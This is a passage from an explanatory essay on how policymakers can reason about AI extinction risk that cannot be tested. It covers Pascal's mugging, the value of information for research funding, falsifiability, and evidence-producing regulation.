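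Decision-makers have often had to choose between very different estimates. Price recalls that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophe of one in 100,000, while engineers put it at about one in 100 launches. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, two of their 135 flights had ended in disaster. The engineers' estimate was much more accurate, although nobody could have tested it beforehand by flying a hundred missions.

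A precaution might also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. The question is fair, because a claim that a policy raises a risk needs as much support as a claim that it lowers one.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by losses gives strange results if the losses have no limit. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the problem comes from huge numbers that are easy to write. In his notation, 3^^3 is more than 7 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than 7 trillion threes. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes his example of a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. A common rule gives simple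 hypotheses higher probabilities. Because 3^^^^3 takes so few symbols to write, the rule doesn't make the threat improbable enough to cancel out the number of victims.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but he also thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. If he gives the promise one chance in a trillion, the mugger can offer ten trillion happy days, which is worth ten happy days on average. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the offer. Pascal eventually hands over his wallet because of a promise he cannot check.

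Narayanan and Kapoor fear that people reason about AI in the same way. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards, perhaps including simulated people. If that loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it would outweigh every other use of public money.

One reply is that tiny possibilities cancel out. Critics told Ord and colleagues that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answered that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. This answer works for pencils, but if the stakes have no limit, the slightest reason to think one choice more dangerous would decide the matter. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* uses this problem in a story about a mugger in a pub, who argues from plausible facts about the long-term future that Pascal's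 descendant should buy him a pint.

Pascal could avoid the problem by capping how good or bad an outcome can count as, or by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Neither solution is fully satisfactory. For instance, a threshold of one in a million would let someone ignore a thousand separate risks of one in two million each, although together they amount to about one in 2,000.

The comparison with mugging fits some arguments about AI but not others. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes apply the term to any case with high stakes, even when the probability isn't small. Price makes the same point about AI, where worried experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. Yudkowsky has said that he meant the mugging to illustrate a fallacy, and that people who worry about extinction shouldn't argue from low probabilities of large effects. Their opponents can still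 say the true probability is tiny, but they then have to give reasons for that estimate.

### What research to fund

Funding decisions depend on what people value as well as on what is true. Congress could cancel NASA's search for extraterrestrials without deciding whether any existed. But we could judge whether research into a danger is worth funding in the same way as we judged the precaution that costs 3.

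If a government thinks that a 1% chance of disaster and a 0.1% chance are equally plausible, its average estimate is 0.55%. The precaution would then save 2.75 on average, slightly less than its cost of 3, so the government should not buy it. But suppose a study could determine which figure is right. Half the time the answer would be 1%, and the government would buy the precaution and gain 2 on average. The other half of the time it would do nothing. The study is therefore worth up to 1, a third of the precaution's cost.

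A study can improve a decision only if its result could change that decision. If a claim can't be tested yet, it may be worth paying for better instruments or methods. If two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, no experiment could distinguish them, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. Research on AI risk seems to lie in between. In a study that brought together worried experts and sceptics, the answers to even the best questions they could find were likely to narrow their disagreement only slightly by 2030.

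### Rules for reasoning without a test

People who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree on how to argue about it. Weinberg's advice to say where science ends is the easiest rule to follow. A forecaster can write that a figure of 3% is a guess, or that it comes from a model nobody has checked. This label keeps readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement, but it doesn't improve the guess.

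People do better to follow Popper's advice and state in advance what would count against their view. Hickman suggests that anyone with a strong opinion about AI risk should be able to name an event that would make them reconsider. But someone could name only events that nobody expects, so critics should also ask how likely each event is.

Predictions about smaller or earlier events can test the reasoning behind a forecast. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a theory of large disasters gives the right frequency for small ones, as astronomers can with asteroids. They also recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations independently, and that a team of devil's advocates try to show that the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones that have real consequences. They had little interest in a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines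 matching human intelligence before 2040, because the question defined intelligence by performance in exams.

Policymakers can also look for measures that make sense over a wide range of estimates. Weinberg describes how engineers largely ended the argument over nuclear plants by building reactors that released no more than a hundredth of the radiation the old rules allowed. Nobody had counted the mutations in 8 billion mice, but the answer mattered much less with so little radiation. Similarly, in the earlier example, a precaution that cost 0.1 instead of 3 would be worth buying at any chance of disaster above 0.02%, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 0.1% could both vote for it.

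Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence agreed, but added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Measures with few downsides may not be enough in that case, and a government that adopted only those would again be assuming that the risk is low.

The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, described the same choice as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless measures, and governments that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that the first rules for AI should therefore be ones that produce evidence, for example by making companies document and report what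 they find. Such rules cost little compared with halting development, and a government can repeal them if the reports contain nothing alarming.
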